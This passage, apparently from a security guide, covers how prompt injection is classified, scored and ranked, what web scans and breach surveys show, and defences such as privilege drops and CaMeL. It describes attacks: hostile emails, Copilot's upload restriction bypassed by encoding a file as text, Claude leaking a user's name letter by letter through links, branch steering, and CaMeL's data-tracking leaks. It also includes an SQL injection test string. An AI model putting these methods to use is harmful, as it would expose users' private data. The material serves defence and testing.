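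The class describes how the application builds its prompt, so it applies whether an attack works once in two attempts or once in two hundred, and it still applies when the model changes. For the same reason, the class can't indicate severity. MITRE calls the consequences "entirely contextual" and gives examples ranging from racial slurs to running code on a server.

The four findings are hard to classify. Singh and colleagues map prompt injection to CWE-1427 and four older classes, which cover cross-site scripting and the injection of SQL, code and system commands. They map a leaked system prompt to CWE-200, the general class for exposing sensitive information, and find no class for misinformation. MITRE warns that indirect injection may belong in a different class from CWE-1427, so the email attack, the most serious conversation-layer finding of the four, has no settled class.

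MITRE's examples suggest a practical solution, which is to record the weaknesses as a chain. In one example, a prompt injection makes a service fetch an address the attacker chose, and the record lists both CWE-1427 and server-side request forgery. With both labels, the report can go to the people who maintain the prompt and to those who maintain the fetching code.

### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an assessor chooses settings for how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what access it requires and whether a victim has to do anything. These give part of the score:

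exploitability = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

The letters stand for the four settings in that order. For an attack over the internet that needs no account and no action by the victim, V, P and U are each 0.85. C is 0.77 if the attack's complexity is low and 0.44 if it is high. Other settings cover the damage to secrecy, integrity and availability, and whether that damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

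Suppose the hostile email causes a serious loss of confidentiality and a slight loss of integrity, and the damage spreads to other components. Its CVSS score is 9.3 (critical) if the assessor rates attack complexity as low, and 7.5 (high) if the assessor rates it as high. Tianpan.co reports a score of 9.3 for EchoLeak. The formula doesn't include a success rate, so the assessor can account for doubts about reliability only through the complexity rating. An attack that works 5% of the time can therefore receive the same score as one that works 95% of the time. CVSS 4.0 adds a setting for attacks that may need several tries, but that setting also has only two values.

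Among the other findings, an open database that strangers can read, change and delete scores 9.8 on CVSS. That is only slightly more than the email, although the attack on the database works every time. The rude reply scores 0 because it causes none of the three kinds of harm that CVSS measures. A leaked prompt scores 5.3 if the assessor counts it as a minor loss of secrecy, or 0 if the assessor follows OWASP's advice and assumes that users can discover hidden context anyway. The lower score is closer to Microsoft's practice, since it doesn't pay for reports of such leaks.

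Some vendors write their own severity scales for AI. In a November 2024 version of its scale, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it takes another user's data, or performs privileged actions for that user, without the user doing anything. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is. Unlike the CVSS formula, this scale uses terms that a reviewer can apply directly to an injection report.

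OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System to supplement CVSS. Version 0.8 includes a risk score for AI agents, a threat multiplier, a mitigation factor, and separate scoring guidance for problems such as tool misuse and manipulated memory. These additions could help distinguish a chatbot that only answers questions from an agent that can move money. But a single score would still go out of date when the supplier changed the model, so a report should also give the number of successes and attempts, the model version, the safeguards in use and the date.

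### A dispute over Copilot

Reprompt, an attack that stole data from Microsoft Copilot users after a single click, became public in January 2026. A week before Microsoft patched it, the security researcher John Russell reported four other findings about Copilot. According to the security blog HackingPassion, they included a system prompt leaked by prompt injection, a way around restrictions on file uploads, and commands that ran in Copilot's sandbox. Microsoft closed the cases, saying the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

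Russell's best argument was that Anthropic's Claude refused all the methods he had tried on Copilot. This suggests that Copilot's behaviour was avoidable, so Microsoft couldn't dismiss it as something every language model does. Also, a company that deliberately restricts uploads presumably wants the restriction to work.

The opposing case rests on Microsoft's published rules, which exclude leaked system prompts and injections that affect only the attacker. The rules don't exclude every command that runs in a sandbox, but a sandbox is meant to contain commands, so running one there crosses no boundary unless it escapes or reaches someone else's data. Claude's refusals are evidence that its training was better in these tests, but not that Copilot gave Russell access to anything belonging to another person.

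Microsoft was probably right about the leaked prompt and, judging by HackingPassion's description, about the sandbox. Its position on the file uploads is weaker because Russell got past the restriction by encoding a file as text, which suggests a gap in a check that ordinary code could enforce. Microsoft could reasonably have declined to pay for that finding and still fixed the gap.

The tianpan.co essay warns that when an AI team closes every injection report as expected behaviour, researchers stop submitting them, including the serious ones. Microsoft didn't close every report that way. It patched Reprompt, which could expose a victim's location, recently opened files and past conversations. To get the same response, Russell would have needed to show, using a second account that he controlled, that an uploaded file or a command in one account could reach data in the other.

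## What the incident record says about priorities

A team that has time for only a week or two of security testing must choose between testing the conversation layer and testing the back end. Collections of reported incidents, scans of the public web and surveys of breached companies are better evidence of which flaws attackers use than bounty rules and severity scores, which help rank flaws already found. Most of this evidence supports starting with the back end and with what the model's tools can reach, although successful prompt injections can easily go unrecorded.

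### How OWASP ranked the risks

Practitioners' votes decided the earlier editions of OWASP's list of ten main risks, but the August 2026 edition also used incident data. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to sort them by type of risk. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for a quarter, so that one unusual year of data couldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

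Prompt injection won the vote and kept first place in the final list. On incidents alone it wouldn't have made the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports. The weighting makes this possible. Suppose a risk's vote v and its incident count d are each put on a scale from 0 to 1, so that

score = 0.75v + 0.25d

A risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents scores 0.75. A risk with the most incidents (d = 1) would still need a vote above two-thirds to outrank it. First place is therefore much better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of what has gone wrong.

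Comparing the votes with the incidents is more useful than the final order. The table draws on Invicti's and Infosecurity Magazine's accounts of the list. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs.

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Vote much higher |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
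| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Incidents much higher |

The incident record includes accidents as well as attacks, since a model can produce misinformation in response to an innocent question. A large number of accidents can lower prompt injection's rank even if the number of attacks has not fallen. A record in a vulnerability database usually means that someone found a flaw, whether or not an attacker ever used it.

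A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent.

### Does strong defence explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). This is probably true of some products, since two of the seven models in the TicketOracle experiment resisted every recorded attack.

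This is a weak explanation for the whole gap. Web developers have fought SQL injection for decades and have a reliable fix, yet it is still common in public vulnerability databases. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* counted SQL injection 11 times and cross-site scripting 19 times in its 295 advisories. Careful teams keep these flaws out of their own products, but the databases also include flaws from everyone else's. Prompt injection should be even harder to keep out, since adaptive attackers defeated most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

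OWASP reads the low incident count as a sign that teams are keeping a real danger under control. That explanation is also hard to disprove without a separate measure of defence, because a high count would have led to the same conclusion that prompt injection is dangerous.

Two rival explanations are that few people attempt serious attacks and that successful attacks leave no clear trace. A hostile email looks like any other message, and the assistant acts with the victim's permissions, so the server's log may show only a normal request. A company might notice that data has leaked and never learn why. Some such cases could be among the 1,075 records that OWASP's classifiers couldn't sort, but the collection wouldn't include attacks that nobody noticed.

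The databases may also record prompt injection under other names. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model was involved, and their weakness labels describe the faulty code. Two researchers therefore labelled 100 advisories by hand for *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, using OWASP's 2025 categories and allowing several labels for each advisory. Prompt injection was the third most common label, with 18 advisories, after supply chain problems (44) and excessive agency (20).

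Of those 18 advisories, 13 were also labelled as excessive agency, improper output handling or both. A system that allows only one label per incident could put all 13 under those other risks, leaving five under prompt injection. The sample is small and covers only open-source software, so it can't be compared directly with OWASP's collection. It still suggests that the labelling method can move prompt injection from near the top of a ranking to near the bottom.

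These explanations can all be partly true, but different evidence would support each one.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Strong defence | Logs of many blocked attacks, and far more incidents at similar products with weak defences |
| Few attacks | Poorly defended decoy assistants, holding attractive fake data, that attackers rarely target |
| No clear trace | Unexplained data leaks that turn out, when investigators replay what the model read, to involve injections |
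| Poor recording | A random sample of OWASP's records in which people who can assign several labels often choose prompt injection |

The last test would be the cheapest, because OWASP already has the records.

Even if injections are rare in the databases, the flaws they exploit may be unusually serious. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that 51.2% of vulnerabilities in which the attack passes through the model were rated critical, compared with about a fifth in the GitHub advisories. However, a critical rating is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed, so some of these flaws may be hard to exploit.

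### Injections on the public web

Scans of the web can partly test whether attacks are rare, because they count planted injections even if no model obeys them. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches, since many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

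Out of 1.2 billion addresses, 9,676 pages (about eight per million) contained a total of 12,075 confirmed injections. The pages belonged to 285 hosts, or roughly one host in 87,000.

Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites, often in response headers, which browsers receive but don't display. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supply for a site to publish, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Only 1.8% came from users' comments and similar contributions, the group that includes the planted concert review.

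Khodayari and colleagues also searched two catalogues of internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They sorted the injections by purpose, and one injection could have more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Don't reuse this page |
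| Detect bots | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

The disruptive group included 157 attempts to trigger commands, such as one that deletes database tables. Together with the attempts to steal data, these make up about 1% of the total. Most of the rest looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies whose software reads their pages. When an owner tells a scraper to print nonsense, this is prompt injection because it overrides someone else's instructions, but it poses little risk to the ticket seller's customers.

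The researchers chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, each in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), including six in which the model also warned about it. Small models that received only a page's plain text followed injections most often, in 8.0% of runs. Plain text omits the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers, such as the code that makes it invisible. Models followed injections less often when they received the page's full code, but some then failed to produce a usable summary because the input was too long.

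Together, the two results suggest that an assistant reading web pages at random would follow an injection roughly once in every eight million pages. Real assistants don't read at random, though, and an attacker targeting a particular product will put the text on pages that product is likely to retrieve. The models in the test also had no tools, so the success rate doesn't show how often an agent would go on to do something harmful.

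Google ran similar scans on several editions of Common Crawl and checked the matches first with its Gemini model and then with human reviewers. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025. But detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

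If that rate continued, the number would triple in a year. But three months is a short period, and Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google didn't estimate how common injections are. A rise from 50 cases to 66 would give the same percentage as a rise from 5,000 to 6,600. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. Copying could also explain this, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected.

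The scans provide evidence that serious attacks on the open web were rare in late 2025 and early 2026, but they provide much less evidence about private channels such as email. They also tend to miss skilled attackers. Both teams began by searching for known phrases, so an injection as carefully worded as the EchoLeak email might never have matched.

### Is prompt injection overrated?

The security blogger chasepd argues that most harmful prompt injections are conventional flaws. If a car dealer's assistant sells a car for one dollar, the purchasing interface must have accepted a price chosen by the buyer, who could have sent the same request without the model. If an assistant reveals another customer's data, it had access to data that the person asking should not have been able to reach. A restaurant's server should reject an order for 18 million glasses of water whoever submits it. An embarrassing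 reply is a failure of the model, but anyone can fake a screenshot of one by editing the page in a browser.

This reasoning works well when the attacker is the user, because the server can check what that user may do, but it works less well for indirect injection. When an employee's assistant reads a hostile email, it acts for the employee, who is allowed to open the files that the attacker wants. An ownership check would correctly approve the request, and the attacker could still get the files.

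The blogger accepts that prompt injection matters when a model has broad capabilities and acts without the user seeing what it does. The example is a coding assistant that opens an untrusted project, finds a hidden instruction and sends the user's private code to an attacker. This requires the user to have let the assistant run the necessary tools without asking, or to have approved each step without reading it.

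Products that meet both conditions have become more common. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that when OWASP's list began, most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and access to files were the norm. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) also links the threat to the growing automation of such products, and says that a company can't solve the problem once and move on.

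Exposure can grow faster than the number of tools. If a product reads c kinds of text that outsiders can write and has t tools that could do harm, an attacker has up to

c × t

combinations to try. A ticket assistant that reads reviews and can look up orders has one. If it also reads emails and web pages, and can issue refunds, change addresses and send messages, it has 12.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects to the attention that excessive agency now gets. He argues that an AI system needs wide powers to find and repair its own security gaps. His argument may justify broad access for an agent used for repairs, but it doesn't justify letting a ticket assistant delete accounts.

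The blogger is right about most direct attacks, and the low incident count fits that view. But the argument depends on what the model can do, so teams should reconsider it whenever they give a product a new tool or source of text.

### What breached companies reported

Surveys of breached companies come closest to distinguishing missing access controls from attacks on the model. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarises a study of 602 organisations that had data breaches. The breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). About one in five organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI.

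That percentage means little without a comparison, because only 40% of all the organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data. If both figures refer to the same controls, about 31% of the organisations without them had an AI-related breach, against 4% of those with them:

(0.20 × 0.92) / 0.60 ≈ 0.31 and (0.20 × 0.08) / 0.40 = 0.04

This gap doesn't prove that the missing controls caused the breaches, since a company that neglects access control probably neglects other things too. The study also covered only organisations that had suffered some kind of breach, so its figures don't measure how common AI-related breaches are among companies in general.

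The reported causes also point to the back end. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes 27% of the AI-related breaches to compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins, and another 27% to badly configured cloud services. The first category may include some prompt injections, because a hijacked assistant can look like a compromised plug-in.

Prompt injection incidents in the study cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Only about 120 organisations reported any AI-related breach, so the prompt injection average must be based on a small number of cases. It is still evidence that successful attacks can be expensive.

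### Where to start with a small budget

Another reason to begin with the back end is that it takes less testing. One request from a second account can show that an ownership check is missing, whereas it takes hundreds of failed injections to show that an attack rarely works. A team could spend its first days listing everything that outsiders and the assistant can reach, trying to open one customer's records from another's account, and looking for exposed databases and keys. These checks would also catch flaws like Lilli's.

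The team should then feed harmful tool calls and replies to the software by hand. If the server rejects them all, injection tests can wait. If it has to accept some because a legitimate user might want the same action, the team should use its remaining time to test whether outsiders' text can trigger those actions. An assistant that answers questions from public pages and has no tools may have no such actions to test. If the assistant reads email and can send files, injection tests should come before any further work on the back end.

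## Repairing each layer and checking the repair

Suppose testers have found two flaws in the ticket assistant. The order lookup pastes the visitor's email address into an SQL query, and a hostile concert review can make the assistant fetch a page from the administrative interface. A developer can remove the SQL flaw completely, but the team can only make the prompt injection succeed less often, so it also has to limit what the assistant can do after obeying a hostile review.

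### Two repairs on the ticket assistant

The developer repairs the query by replacing the pasted text with a placeholder, then writes a regression test, a small program that repeats an old failure to check that it hasn't come back. This one sends `nobody' OR 'a'='a` to the order lookup and passes only if the result contains no orders. It should also send a real customer's address and confirm that the lookup returns that customer's orders, because a lookup that never returned anything would pass the first check. The developer should also run the test on the old code, because a test that passes there isn't testing the flaw.

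This test needs only one hostile string, because a placeholder stops all of them in the same way. The test is meant to catch a later change that undoes the repair.

The hostile review has no such repair. Adding a rule to the prompt, installing a filter or switching models may stop the review that worked last week, but another wording may still succeed. Large companies have the same problem. Willison describes an attack that Håkon Måløy found in Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in a source document made Copilot alter the text it was drafting and copy the instructions into the new document. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before the details became public, but still had none that covered the whole class of attack.

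The team should therefore assume that a review will sometimes hijack the assistant, and repair the tool. TicketOracle's tool accepts any web address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build the address itself from an event identifier it has checked. A hijacked assistant could then fetch the wrong concert but not the list of administrators, and a regression test can confirm this, as it does for the query.

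### What each control guarantees

The table lists the usual controls, starting with those closest to the model.

| Control | What it guarantees | How to recheck it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Nothing, though attacks may succeed less often | Repeated adaptive attacks |
| Input filter | Nothing, though it may stop familiar attacks | Adaptive attacks, and a count of harmless texts it blocks |
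| Model training | Nothing, though attacks may succeed less often | Adaptive attacks on each new model |
| Validation of tool calls in code | No call that breaks the written rule will run | Forbidden calls written by hand |
| Permissions tied to the requesting user | The assistant can't reach what that user can't | Requests from a second account |
| Blocked network destinations | The server can't contact them directly | Connection attempts from the server |
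| Human approval | Somebody had the chance to refuse | Planted requests that look dangerous |
| Logging | A record of what happened, if the log is complete | A test attack that staff must trace |

In a public challenge that Willison describes, people emailed an assistant to try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt included instructions never to disclose credentials or run commands because of an email. All 6,000 attempts failed. The model's training, rather than those instructions, may be the main reason, and Willison warns that a more sophisticated attack could still succeed.

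*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences under adaptive attack. For each attack goal, a language model revised the hostile text over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. The filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an assistant running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 66.7% to 43.9%, because it removed harmless text that the assistant needed. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases.

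Training a model to rank its sources lowers the success rate too, but the ranking remains a learned tendency.

Validation in code is the first control in the table that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. If a tool must accept web addresses, the code should convert each one to a standard form, then reject private addresses, addresses for the machine it runs on, and redirects to either. If the model writes whole SQL queries, the application can parse each query, reject any that would change data, and run the rest from a read-only account.

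A rule in code can still permit too much. Anthropic restricted Claude's tool for fetching web pages to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't get Claude to attach private data to an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had fetched. According to Willison, Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following the link for each letter in turn. Paul recovered the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. This repair is easy to recheck, since the tool should refuse every link on a test page regardless of the model's output.

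The order tool should tie permissions to the user by taking the customer's identity from the login session, never from the model. It then searches only that customer's orders, even if the model's request names another customer. A hostile review can still cause the model to misuse the customer's own data.

Network limits can block requests that the tool's own checks miss. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian advise blocking all outgoing connections by default and allowing only those the product needs. They also advise requiring a login for administrative pages instead of trusting requests because of where they come from. TicketOracle needs that login because its assistant and administrative interface share a machine, so a request between them never reaches a firewall at the network's edge. A list of permitted sites also fails if one of them forwards requests elsewhere, as Bing did in the attacks on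 Copilot.

Human approval works only if the person approves the exact action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who approves a reply to an email. If her approval covers any use of the sending tool, a hidden instruction can use it up on a message containing her private data, and her reply never goes out. A request to approve a refund should therefore show the order, the amount and the receiving account, and the code should carry out only that refund.

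David C recommends logging tool calls and possibly the model's full input and output. Logging doesn't prevent attacks by itself, but an attacker usually needs several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls can be an early warning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends audit logs to help investigate incidents.

### Privileges that drop with what the model reads

David C passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If T(x) is the set of tools that person x may use, the model may use

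T(user) ∩ T(author 1) ∩ … ∩ T(author n)

where the authors are everyone whose text is in the context. A customer may look up their own orders and ask for refunds, but a stranger who posts a review may do neither on that customer's account. Once the assistant has read the review, it loses both tools, and an instruction hidden in the review can no longer use them.

Dongol proved a related result with a proof-checking program. The proof compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the imaginary one. An agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call.

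The timing of a tool's removal is important. Suppose an agent reads a hostile email, then reads a secret, then loses its sending tool. The injection can make the agent send the secret before the tool is removed. Removing the tool after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret isn't safe either, because the agent's memory may already contain private data.

Dongol's proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that secret data doesn't affect when the model follows an injection. It covers leaks but not other harm, such as a deleted account. It also requires a plan fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply to TicketOracle's assistant, which chooses each call after seeing the last result. For such products, the privilege-drop rule is sensible but unproven.

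The rule also makes the assistant less useful. A customer who reads some reviews and then asks for a refund is refused and has to start a new conversation. If the application carries a summary of the old conversation into the new one, it should carry the restriction over too, since a review may have influenced the summary. The rule has to cover the reply as well as the tools, because a reply that loads an image can send data out.

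Governments give similar but broader advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with agencies in Canada, New Zealand, the UK and elsewhere, says never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access.

### How CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) lets an agent keep some of its tools after it reads untrusted text. A privileged model writes the plan without seeing untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

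Suppose a customer asks the ticket assistant to email their booking to the venue's access desk. The desk's address is on the event page, where outsiders can also post reviews.

1. The privileged model reads the customer's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
page = read_event_page("Metallica")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the access desk's email", page)
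booking = get_booking(customer)
send_email(address, booking)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The quarantined model reads the page and returns a value of the expected type, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the address.
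5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the labels on the call's arguments and allows or denies it.

A hostile review can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL's guarantee about the order of actions means the review can't add a line to the program or change which tools run, but without the policy check the attacker would still receive the booking. A suitable policy denies the call because the booking is private and the address came from a page that outsiders can write on.

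The policy would also deny the call if the address were genuine, because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. This is one reason CaMeL completes fewer tasks. Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL on 57 ordinary tasks. The last two columns show how often their adaptive attacks succeeded.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
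|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

With CaMeL, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 17 of the 40 tasks it could otherwise do, while attack success fell by only 1.3 percentage points, which seems a small benefit for so many lost tasks. However, the attackers had only six rounds of revision, and more rounds would probably help them more against the undefended model than against CaMeL. All five models tested are small or inexpensive, so a stronger planner might complete more tasks.

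*SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar trade-off. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design completed 59, with a somewhat higher attack success rate. Its developers had an interest in their design comparing well, though their CaMeL figures fall within the range that Ma and colleagues measured.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its policy checks on. A buyer who sees a high completion figure for such a system should therefore ask whether the checks were on when the figure was measured.

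### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL doesn't ensure that the quarantined model's output is true. If a review falsely says that the concert is cancelled, the assistant may repeat the claim to the customer without making any forbidden call.

The design also treats the customer's request as trusted, so hostile text that a customer pastes into the chat reaches the planner directly. *PACE* (2026) raises a similar problem with products whose planner receives descriptions written by outsiders. If the ticket assistant loads an outsider's tool, its description could influence the plan before CaMeL labels anything.

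Some requests leave the whole plan to untrusted text, as when a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. A planner can't plan this task without reading the list. Such requests are also the most dangerous. Adaptive attacks on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 79.2% of the time on these tasks, compared with 32.3% when the user specified the action and all its details.

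Garby and colleagues found two gaps in how CaMeL tracks private data. One comes from code that doesn't run. Suppose a program starts with two public variables, `tmp` and `rich`, both true. If a customer's balance is above some threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false. If `tmp` is still true, the program sets `rich` to false. At the end, `rich` is true only if the balance is high. But in that case the program never changed `rich`, so it is still labeled public, and the program can send an email that depends on it.

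The other gap is in the loop that retries after a policy blocks a program. Whether the policy blocks the program can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the private data, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

Either leak requires the privileged model to write an unusual program, which untrusted data normally can't make it do. The gaps therefore undermine CaMeL's claim to a guarantee more than they affect its everyday use, unless hostile text has got into the request itself.

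### Six simpler or stricter patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL with five other designs. All six are meant to stop an agent that has read untrusted text from taking a harmful action because of it.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make it pick the wrong action, if the text is in the request |
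| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted values by name, without seeing them | Change the values |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Change the values, unless a policy stops it |
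| Context-minimisation | The application deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the step taken before the deletion |

The ticket seller could use several of these patterns. Questions about orders suit the action-selector pattern, because a link to the customer's latest order answers most of them and the model never has to read the order. For reviews, a separate model could read each one and return only a rating from one to five and a topic from a fixed list. An attacker could then falsify only the rating and topic of their own review, which they could also do by posting an ordinary fake review. If customers want to read the reviews, the website can show the original text without passing it through the model.

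Context-minimisation addresses direct attacks, such as the demand for a one-dollar car. The model turns the customer's message into a search for current offers, and the application deletes the message before the model writes the quote.

For a product with a narrow job, these restrictions are easier to check than CaMeL and may barely reduce its usefulness, because the product never needed the flexibility they remove. CaMeL makes more sense when users ask for combinations of actions that the developer couldn't list in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that fully general agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

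### Follow-up work and products in 2026

CaMeL checks a policy only when a tool is about to run, so a plan may fail at its last step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan first. It converts the program into a map of every order in which its steps could run, and a standard verification tool searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. For the ticket seller, one rule might be that a manager must approve a refund before it is issued. If the tool finds a path that leads to a refund without approval, it returns that path to the privileged model, which revises the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

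Garby and colleagues rebuilt the tracking of private data with machine-checked proofs. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved plans that had marked untrusted data as trusted. The proofs can't prevent that, so a reviewer should check every place where a plan marks untrusted data as trusted.

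Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planner can't look at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with about four for agents with ordinary tools. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models. It remained vulnerable to what the researchers call branch steering, in which an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice makes the agent follow a branch that the planner wrote for real notices.

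Products can also consist of several agents that pass messages to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extended CaMeL to cover those messages and found that most of the performance loss came from protecting the individual agents, while protecting the messages usually added less.

The controls in commercial products tend to be simpler. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Policy, which enforces access rules while an agent runs. The rules are in Cedar, a language made for writing access rules, so a security team can read them without knowing how the model works. Anthropic's restriction on which pages Claude may fetch is a similar rule.

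Teams that combine such products need to test them together. *CONTINUITY* (2026) gives an example in which a compromised component discards the record of where the data came from before the approval step. The approval is tied to one exact action, but it can't take the data's origin into account.

### Rechecking after a repair

For a repair in code, the team saves the request that exposed the flaw as a regression test and runs it after every change. To test controls on tool calls, the team can replace the model with a few lines of code that always write the forbidden call. The test then takes seconds, gives the same result every time and covers the worst behaviour of any model the product might use. If a control passes only when a real model is connected, it depends on that model's behaviour and belongs with the controls that offer no guarantee.

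After repairing the model or its prompt, the team repeats its adaptive attacks with the same scenarios and number of attempts. Rerunning the attacks that worked last time is a useful first check, but the team also needs new attacks adapted to the repair. Every round of testing should also include ordinary tasks because, as Dongol points out, a monitor that denies every call would meet the definition of security.

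Testing a defence with one model gives only weak evidence of how it will perform with another. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, adaptive attacks beat the filter DataFilter 33.4% of the time when it protected GPT-4o-mini and 1.5% of the time when it protected Claude Haiku 4.5. A defence's effect on the share of tasks completed also varies by model. DRIFT, which restricts an agent to actions that fit the user's request, raised that share from 63.2% to 66.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 89.5% to 59.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

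A new model therefore needs a new round of attacks, even if the supplier describes it as safer. In TicketOracle, the same hardened prompt stopped the planted review on one model and failed every time on another. The team should pin the model's exact version where the supplier allows it, so that an update can't change the product between tests. A new tool or source of text also calls for another round.

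The kind of task can matter as much as the model. Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls to those that the user's request seems to need, reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed by only 3.5 percentage points on the 57 tasks above. On a second, more open-ended set, the share fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. A team that chose Progent based on the first result could end up with a product that hardly works.

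### Signs that a repair isn't working

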